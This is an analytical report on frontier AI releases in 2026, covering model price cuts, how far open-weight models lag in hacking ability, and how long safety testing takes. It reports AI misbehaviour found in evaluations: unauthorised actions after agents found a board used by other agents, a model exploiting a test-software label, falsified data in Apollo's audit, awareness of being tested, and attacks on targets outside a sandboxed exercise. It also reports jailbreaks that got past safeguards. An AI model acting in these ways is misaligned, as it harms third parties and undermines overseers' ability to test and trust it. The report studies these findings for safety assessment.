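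The September tests covered GPT-6 Sol, so none of these results apply directly to GPT-6.1 Sol, the model that OpenAI says nearly matches Astra. GPT-6 Sol was five points behind Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol narrowed that gap to one point and gained 12 points on a test of command-line work, a skill that hacking also requires. Its exploit scores may therefore be higher than GPT-6 Sol's.

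### New models get new tests, but price cuts may not

Developers generally published safety documents for the cheaper models. Anthropic published a separate system card for Opus 5, in which it concluded that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5. OpenAI added tests of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on the day it released the two models.

These tests showed differences that tests of Astra alone would have missed. In one, an agent could discover a message board used by what appeared to be other AI agents. In the runs where it found the board, Astra tried to communicate 27% of the time and never carried out the unauthorised action that the test was designed to detect. GPT-6 Sol tried to communicate about as often, but carried out the action in 11% of runs, compared with 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna neither tried to communicate nor carried out the action.

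GPT-6 Sol also has an advantage in monitoring. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts, which is harder if the model can control what it writes there. On reasoning of similar length, GPT-6 Sol followed instructions about how to reason in 23% of cases, compared with 61% for Astra.

The cheap models' safety also changed between versions. On one test of responses to hacking requests in chat, the average safety score fell from 98.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 95.1% for GPT-6 Luna, so the shortfall from a perfect score more than tripled. GPT-6 Sol's shortfall more than doubled from its predecessor's. OpenAI calls these declines modest and notes that refusals are only one layer of protection. Both GPT-6 models handled dangerous biology requests better than their predecessors did.

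OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the safeguards it had designed for GPT-5.6 because it rated both models High rather than Critical. It had strengthened the protections for Astra, partly by monitoring all of the model's tool use for signs that it was acting against its instructions, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. The case for giving the cheaper models lighter protection therefore depends heavily on the ratings being right. OpenAI also didn't run the Critical-level biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level.

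Such shortcuts help OpenAI keep up with its own releases. It published Astra's system card on 3 September and the additions on 22 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October and covered updated versions of the two models. OpenAI published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. These were five sets of safety results in 75 days, about one every 19 days after the first.

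The July cut to Luna's price was different because the model stayed the same. In the system card of 9 July, OpenAI had already treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both hacking and biology. Three weeks later it cut Luna's price by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the cut, discusses efficiency and customers' budgets but mentions no new safety assessment. In August, OpenAI published a system card for new versions of Sol and Luna, and kept the same ratings and safeguards. The July versions stayed in use in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so the new card contained no reassessment of the Luna used there.

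Luna had the same abilities and refused the same requests on 31 July as on 29 July, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that a price cut doesn't require new tests of the model. But the same budget now bought five times as many attempts at a jailbreak. For $1,000, a user could run about 35,700 sessions of 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, up from about 7,100. If each session is an independent attempt with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from about 13% to 51%. An assessment of a price cut would need to check whether monitoring and account bans can cope with several times as many attempts, rather than repeat the tests of what the model can do.

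Anthropic set different safeguards for its cheaper models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. It expected Opus 5's hacking classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The classifiers let users search source code for flaws but blocked them from writing exploits. Opus 5.5 launched with a lower price and stronger safeguards, and was the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's for hacking and biology. Anthropic describes it as performing at Fable 5.1's level on most work. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that it also went through Anthropic's most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups evaluated it.

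The safeguards on one model can also depend on the abilities of another. At first, Opus 4.8 answered the biology questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. After Anthropic released Opus 5, those questions went to it instead, and it scored higher than Opus 4.8 on all of Anthropic's life-science tests. People whose questions were blocked could then get help from a more capable model, even though Fable 5 hadn't changed. The cheaper model's test results therefore matter when assessing the flagship's safeguards.

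EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cut the price of its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, while adding stricter controls on hacking, which it acknowledged could hinder some legitimate security research. In September, OpenAI had withdrawn its planned flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model misbehaved, according to Schenck's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol became the first model of that generation to reach the public.

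### Efficiency or a price war

Both companies say they are passing on savings from lower operating costs. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 needs less computation to serve than Opus 5. OpenAI attributes its July cuts to better models, better software for running them and fewer repeated steps by its agents. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on its chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. It also reports that experiments run by Sol made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

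Those two gains don't account for an 80% price cut. If they are separate and compound, they reduce costs by about 30%. OpenAI lists other improvements without giving figures, and Luna may have gained more than Sol did, but lower profit margins could still explain part of the cut.

Competition gave OpenAI a reason to cut its prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, while this one came after three weeks, and that cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on both American companies. Woolf points out that, at its old price, Luna would have lost to a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Customers can also switch easily, often by changing one setting in their software. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price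 war that was making it harder for them to profit from their models.

The two explanations are compatible, since greater efficiency makes a price war affordable. But competition makes the timing of price cuts harder for safety teams to predict. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released their cheaper models within hours of each other. A company can also respond to a rival by cutting the price of a model it already sells, without training a new one or sending anything to testers.

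### Flagship prices rose before they fell

Prices for the most capable models did not fall in the same way. OpenAI's best model in June was GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 for input and $30 for output, and in September it was Astra, at $10 and $50. Popular AI (2026) calculated in *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* that Astra cost 2.5 times as much as Sol for every type of token, because Sol had become cheaper by then. Even after the November cut, OpenAI's flagship cost 60% more for input and a third more for output than its flagship had in June. Anthropic kept Fable at $10 and $50 for five months. It had charged $5 and $25 for its Opus models since Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*), and lowered those prices only with Opus 5.5.

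A flagship model's cost per task can fall faster than its token price. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost, although its input and output prices were only 20% lower. Woolf cites figures showing that the average cost per token for customers of Vercel, a company that gives software developers access to many models, had fallen to 43% of its April level by October, but their total spending rose.

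OpenAI's ratings can also be used to roughly estimate the price of dangerous capability, which ordinary benchmarks can't. On 9 July, the cheapest OpenAI model rated High in hacking and biology was GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 for input and $6 for output. By 22 September, 75 days later, it was GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 and $0.50, a 10-fold drop for input and a 12-fold drop for output. The price of Astra, the line in which OpenAI first found Critical hacking ability, fell by only a fifth in the 75 days from 3 September to 17 November.

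OpenAI's High rating covers a wide range of ability. GPT-6 Luna failed on every recent flaw, which puts it towards the weaker end in hacking. In biology it passed two of OpenAI's four High-level indicators, both of which test whether a model can solve problems in laboratory work. Some users don't even have to pay the token price. In July, free users of Codex and ChatGPT Work already had access to GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI also treated as High in both areas.

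## How soon a new capability spreads to other models and more users

OpenAI and Anthropic still control who uses their models after a price cut, but they can't control who uses a capability once another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In 2026, the best open-weight models were three to seven months behind the best closed ones by most measurements, though some tests suggested a gap of up to ten months.

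### Why leading developers reach a new ability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread with a simple model. A developer spends an amount *i* on computing power for training. The chips turn that money into computation, and the training methods turn the computation into performance, *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ is the efficiency of the hardware and *f*ₐ is the efficiency of the training methods. As they improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The researchers call this the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

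Suppose a dangerous ability appears only above a certain level of performance. The developer with the largest budget reaches that level first. Gains in efficiency then make it affordable for a mid-sized company and eventually for an individual. By then the first developer has used the same gains to build something stronger, so it keeps finding new abilities first while the older ones spread. The largest companies have also increased their spending faster than others and kept more of their methods secret, which extends their lead.

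Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". While only a few companies have the ability, they can measure it and warn governments, and defenders can use the stronger model to find weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to approved organisations so that they could do this. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

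The head start is useful only if the leading developer notices the danger, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some abilities may become apparent only after broad release. It also helps less where attack is easier than defence. Even with a very good protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some dangers may also start with developers other than the leaders. The protein model AlphaFold needed about a thousandth of the computation used for OpenAI's GPT-3, so a much smaller developer could build a specialised biological model.

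Developers seem to catch up with leading models faster than gains in training efficiency alone would allow. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about one eleventh of the training computation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored two points lower on Epoch's index of general ability. In image recognition, the computation needed for a fixed result halved every nine months, according to research that Pilz and colleagues cite. At that rate, an elevenfold reduction would take about 31 months. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and training methods for language models may improve faster than those for image recognition. Still, the gap between six and 31 months is large enough to suggest that followers have other ways to catch up, such as building on published weights or training on the answers of closed models.

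### The lag in general ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on this index. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January.

Those lags look longer when the points are converted into time. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months. The two measures differ probably in part because the record moves in jumps. If a closed model raises it from 148 to 153 and an open-weight model reaches 149 four months later, the lag is four months, even though the open-weight model has covered only a fifth of the jump.

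Each model's score is also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model in its May data, runs from 148 to 159 points. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored 158, so the interval covers more than eight months of OpenAI's progress.

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. An analysis of 17 benchmarks set a series of score thresholds on each and measured how long after the first closed model crossed a threshold the first open-weight model did, using about 110 crossings in all. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. By 2026, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers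 generally can't see.

The obvious explanation for open-weight models' longer lag on private tests is contamination, or training methods that raise scores on public tests. But the private results may exaggerate the lag. Some testers run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics test, which could have made closed models reach its thresholds earlier.

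### The UK institute's hacking tests

For safety, the lag in specific dangerous abilities matters more than the lag in general ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measures the lag in hacking. The institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the open-weight model most capable at hacking when they were released.

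The first part of the study used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, analysing unfamiliar programs and breaking codes. The institute chose them from its full set of 96 so it could compare the scores with earlier results. It rated 18 as suitable for a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

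At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In similar internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the institute had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

The second part measured whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. The main test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack took 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been at the frontier of hacking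 ability when it was new.

The upper end of the institute's 4-to-7-month estimate comes from the network tests, which the institute treats as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they are probably slightly stronger than they look.

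At the developers' advertised prices, a network run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's low price is partly misleading because the model made less progress. Short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time allow a fairer comparison. On these tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

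DeepSeek therefore cut the cost of these tasks 45-fold within five months of Opus 4.5's release. At the 13-fold annual decline that Roodman found for general benchmarks, the same drop would have taken about 18 months. This comparison covers only tasks easy enough for both models to solve reliably, but it shows that hacking ability below the frontier can become cheap quickly.

### CAISI's results and the models that followed

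CAISI reached nearly the same conclusion about GLM-5.2 with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, four months older, and its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, six months older. To compare models that took different tests, CAISI gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. It assumes that the chance of success is

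1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the scores that best fit all the results together. A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The overall comparison used 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

CAISI's software tests show the same difference between public and private benchmarks. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview scored 90%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months. On the private test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, a four-month-old model.

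GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, it refused none. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI got these results by prompting alone.

Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 a month after GLM-5.2's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack in the test, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. On the simulated company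 network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and the leading models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The gap was much smaller on the long attack scenarios in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. Irregular reports that no publicly evaluated model had solved any of these scenarios by the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in July, no more than about half a year later. The best closed models were still much more reliable on the hardest tests, however.

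The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than on general tests. This is plausible, because a model trained on a closed model's answers would learn little about hacking if safeguards had blocked the answers on that subject. If so, the safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open-weight models.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August but delayed publishing the weights. How the model ranks depends heavily on the test. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public benchmark, but did worse than Western models on other security and programming tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months, based on an October index that covers only hacking, while the CyberGym result alone would suggest that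 the lag had disappeared.

Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has a strong ability to build complete working attacks without human help. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in emphasising the danger of unprotected rivals, but other testers also found a large improvement. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

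These results don't establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. If Epoch measures its lag from the August launch, GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The evidence that a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the Mythos class is stronger. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

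Defenders had longer to prepare than this five-month lag because they could start at the restricted release of Mythos Preview on 7 April. From then until November, they had at least seven months before anyone could download a model that matched the Mythos class on these tests. They had less time if GLM-5.3 was already close enough to be dangerous.

### Why the studies disagree about whether the lag is shrinking

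| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Up to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| 17 benchmarks, public / private | Early 2026 | 4–6 / 8–10 |
| UK AISI, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| UK AISI, hacking | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| CAISI, hacking / overall | GLM-5.2 | 4 / 6 |
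| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 5 |

In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) took the UK study as evidence that the gap in hacking was closing. The gap on Epoch's general index widened slightly, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. These findings can all be true, because a developer can catch up in hacking while falling behind in other work.

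The change from three months to four on Epoch's general index may not mean much, because Epoch updated its scores between the two studies as new results came in. The gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, for example, was about 6 points in the October data and less than 3 in the May data. A revision of that size can easily change which closed model an open-weight model appears to match.

The timing of a study also affects its result. If an open-weight model matches a closed model that is *L* months older, the lag is *L* months on the day of release. It then grows by one month every month until a better open-weight model appears. If such models appear every *T* months, each with the same initial lag, the average over time is

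*L* + *T*/2

If the lag is four months at release and a new model comes out every four months, the lag grows to eight months between releases and averages six. A study published just after a strong release will therefore find a shorter lag than one that averages over the year, even if nothing about the competition has changed. Most of the hacking estimates are based on only one or two models, so a single release can change them by months.

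All of these studies measure past lags, but defenders need to know how soon open-weight models will match today's frontier. After a sudden advance, the next lag can differ from past ones. In July, UK AISI warned that GLM-5.2's 4-month lag couldn't predict how soon open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro later provided a partial answer, and the institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

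The best evidence that the lag has shortened is that UK AISI's estimates of the lag in hacking ability fell between 2025 and mid-2026, because the institute used similar tests in both periods. There is no good evidence that the lag kept shrinking in the second half of 2026. But the models that anyone could download became much more capable, so a lag of the same length now ends with the release of a more dangerous model.

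### From published weights to widespread use

Not everyone can run a model on their own computer once its weights are published. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on expensive data-centre chips that few individuals own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the most advanced models within a year. Compared with the open-weight lag, this suggests that people who can rent servers may get access to a new ability some months before people with a powerful home computer. Epoch AI's estimate is more than a year old and concerns general performance, so it may not apply to long hacking tasks.

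Cost is a small obstacle for someone who rents, since a long attack run cost $46 or less in the UK figures. The main difference from home use is that a hosting company can identify and ban customers who misuse a model, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can.

Many people may also ignore a model they could download. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but reported few downloads. Download counts leave out people who use a model through a hosting company, and a few users can still be dangerous if they include skilled attackers. Even so, the release date of a model's weights is a poor guide to when most people will start to use a new capability.

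A new capability can spread faster through free tiers than through open weights. GPT-5.6 Terra reached free users of Codex and ChatGPT Work within about five weeks of its restricted release, although OpenAI's safeguards still apply to them.

Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities found that lower token prices were increasing use so much that total spending rose. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource goes up when it becomes cheaper.

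According to Vercel figures that Woolf cites, customers spent more in total while paying 43% as much per token, so they must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens (1/0.43). Much of that growth could come from existing customers running more agents rather than from new users.

Demand can also move to a new model within days. Mills reports that use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose 172% in one week in September, making it the most used model on OpenRouter. Launch-week demand may not last, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who can switch models easily. But within a week, such a surge can nearly triple the number of conversations safety teams have to monitor, long before they can expand a monitoring system designed for the old volume.

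## How long safety evaluation takes and how much time testers get

The quickest safety tests of an AI model finish within hours, and the slowest take more than a year to prepare and run. Since late 2024, outside testers have usually had between three days and three weeks with a new frontier model before its release, which is enough time for some kinds of test but not others.

How long a test takes depends partly on how much of it can happen at once. Suppose a test needs *N* runs of *d* hours each, and the testers can carry out *k* runs in parallel. The computing part then takes about

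*d* × *N*/*k*

hours, and never less than *d*. A hundred ten-hour runs take 20 hours if testers can do 50 at a time, but more than eight days if a limit on their access allows only five. Extra computing power can't shorten a single run, and it does little for the people who have to build the test and work out what the results mean.

### Automated benchmarks

To run a benchmark, testers need a set of questions, access to the model and a rule for grading answers. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The questions don't depend on one another, so a computer can send them all at once and return a score within hours.

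Building the test takes much longer. A score means little until testers know how well people do, so SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the virology questions, recruited 36 experts to answer them. The experts averaged 22%, compared with 56% for Astra. Testers can do this work before a model exists and reuse it for the next one.

Testers can't interpret the results in advance. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. OpenAI's warning threshold was 80%, so whether Astra passed it depended on how the company treated refusals. OpenAI cautiously used the higher score. On a protein test, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. When OpenAI's staff analysed the transcripts, they found that some unfinished versions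 of the model had worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test software contained "single_true". The staff could not have learned this from the scores alone, and OpenAI is retiring the test.

Benchmarks also become less useful when models start to get nearly everything right, and replacements can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

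### Long agent tasks

In a long agent task, testers give the model a goal, a set of tools and a computer to work on. They get back either finished work or a failure, along with a record of everything the model did. A single attempt can take more than a day. When OpenAI asked Astra to attack a widely used browser, the model took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and combine them into a working attack. OpenAI's experts then found that they had given it a version missing some of the official version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

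Astra could use up to 64 helper agents, so it was already doing much of this work in parallel. The remaining steps had to be done in order because each depended on the one before. The experts couldn't speed it up with hints either, because OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do alone.

Testers can save time and money by setting a shorter time limit. OpenAI cut the limit from ten hours to five in a test of whether models can improve other AI models. However, a model that fails in five hours might succeed in ten. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, partly because longer runs could reveal more capability.

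An outside company can do a lot of testing in a short time if its tasks are ready. Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

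### Simulated networks and the December report on Astra

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing models, such as the 32-step one on which GLM-5.2 stalled. A test run takes hours, but experts need months to build a new range, and a capable model can make it obsolete almost immediately.

UK AISI's newest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it and deliberately left no route in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), the institute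 had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

AISI published these results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December, 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and 14 days after it released the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra. These intervals measure how long the public waited for this evidence after each model went on sale. They don't establish how long the tests took or whether they began before or after release.

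In this case the delay probably did little harm, because OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical for hacking at launch. The institute also switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer could do. But if OpenAI had rated the model too low, people outside the company and the institute might have waited until December to find out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and they could have used that advice in September.

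### Expert attacks on safeguards

In red-teaming, experts attack a model's safeguards and list the jailbreaks they find, with an estimate of how much each one lets an attacker get from the model. Finding a weakness can be quick. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards.

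The developer then has to fix the weakness, and someone has to attack the fixed version. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI could not check this itself. A testing window can therefore be long enough to find a flaw but too short to confirm that the fix works.

Even a long search that finds nothing leaves considerable doubt. Puresource News reports that people taking part in a reward programme spent over 1,000 hours attacking Claude Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. If attackers find one at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in *t* hours is

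e^(−λ*t*)

This chance is 5% when λ is about 3/*t*. Testers could therefore spend a thousand hours without finding a jailbreak even if the average rate is one every 333 hours or so. After release, a thousand users can together spend 333 hours in 20 minutes. Most of them are less skilled than professional testers, and the developer can ban those it catches, but they can still put in far more hours than the testers.

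### Audits of the model's own behaviour

In a behavioural audit, testers count how often a model misbehaves in realistic situations, so they need many runs to detect rare misbehaviour. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. At that rate, testers would have about a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 100 runs, the number Apollo used for GPT-5.6 Sol. They would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance.

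Apollo completed 10,000 runs and another 20,000 for comparison, although it had only three days to test the model and fast access to its written reasoning for only two of them. Interpreting the results was harder. In 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the limited time, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

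UK AISI had a similar difficulty. It gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment that appeared to have an internet connection, and didn't state whether the model could use it. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute couldn't tell whether it would attack real targets. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the results. Testers can design follow-up experiments only after they have seen the first results, so a short testing period tends to end when they have only just learned what to test next.

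### Uplift trials: the wet-lab study by Active Site

How long an uplift trial takes depends on how fast people can work. The research organisation Active Site ran one from June to August 2025 to test whether AI helped beginners in a biology laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together represent the process of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

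*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the AI group nonetheless did better on 16 of 17 measures of success. This suggests that AI gave some help, although the measures overlap and so are not 16 independent pieces of evidence.

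By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 6.6% to roughly 22%, but would probably miss a doubling. Adding participants would make the result more precise but require more laboratory space, supervision and recruitment.

The eight weeks in the laboratory were a small part of the work. METR (2026) reports that four people worked on the project for more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. The trial cost $1.9 million, within the range METR gives for leading biology benchmarks, so METR sees the need for skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR published its lessons from the trial in February 2026, about half a year after the experiment ended.

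A faster kind of uplift trial replaces laboratory work with computer tasks, but it doesn't measure laboratory skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found that beginners with AI outperformed beginners with only the internet, and sometimes even experts, on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. Together with the Active Site result, this suggests that it is much easier to learn from a model what to do in a laboratory than to gain the skill to do it. If so, a developer that relies on the faster trial will tend to overestimate the danger from beginners.

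Developers don't wait for such trials. OpenAI gave Astra the safeguards for High biological ability based on its quicker tests, and noted that laboratory studies might later change that judgement. Such caution can make up for missing evidence, but some legitimate researchers then face unnecessary refusals. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests can be trusted. It proposes this only for releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by strengthening a closed model's safeguards when a trial reveals a danger.

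### How long outside testers have had

Most of the published testing windows come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen that quotes system cards and testers' reports. Miclchen prepared it with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results.

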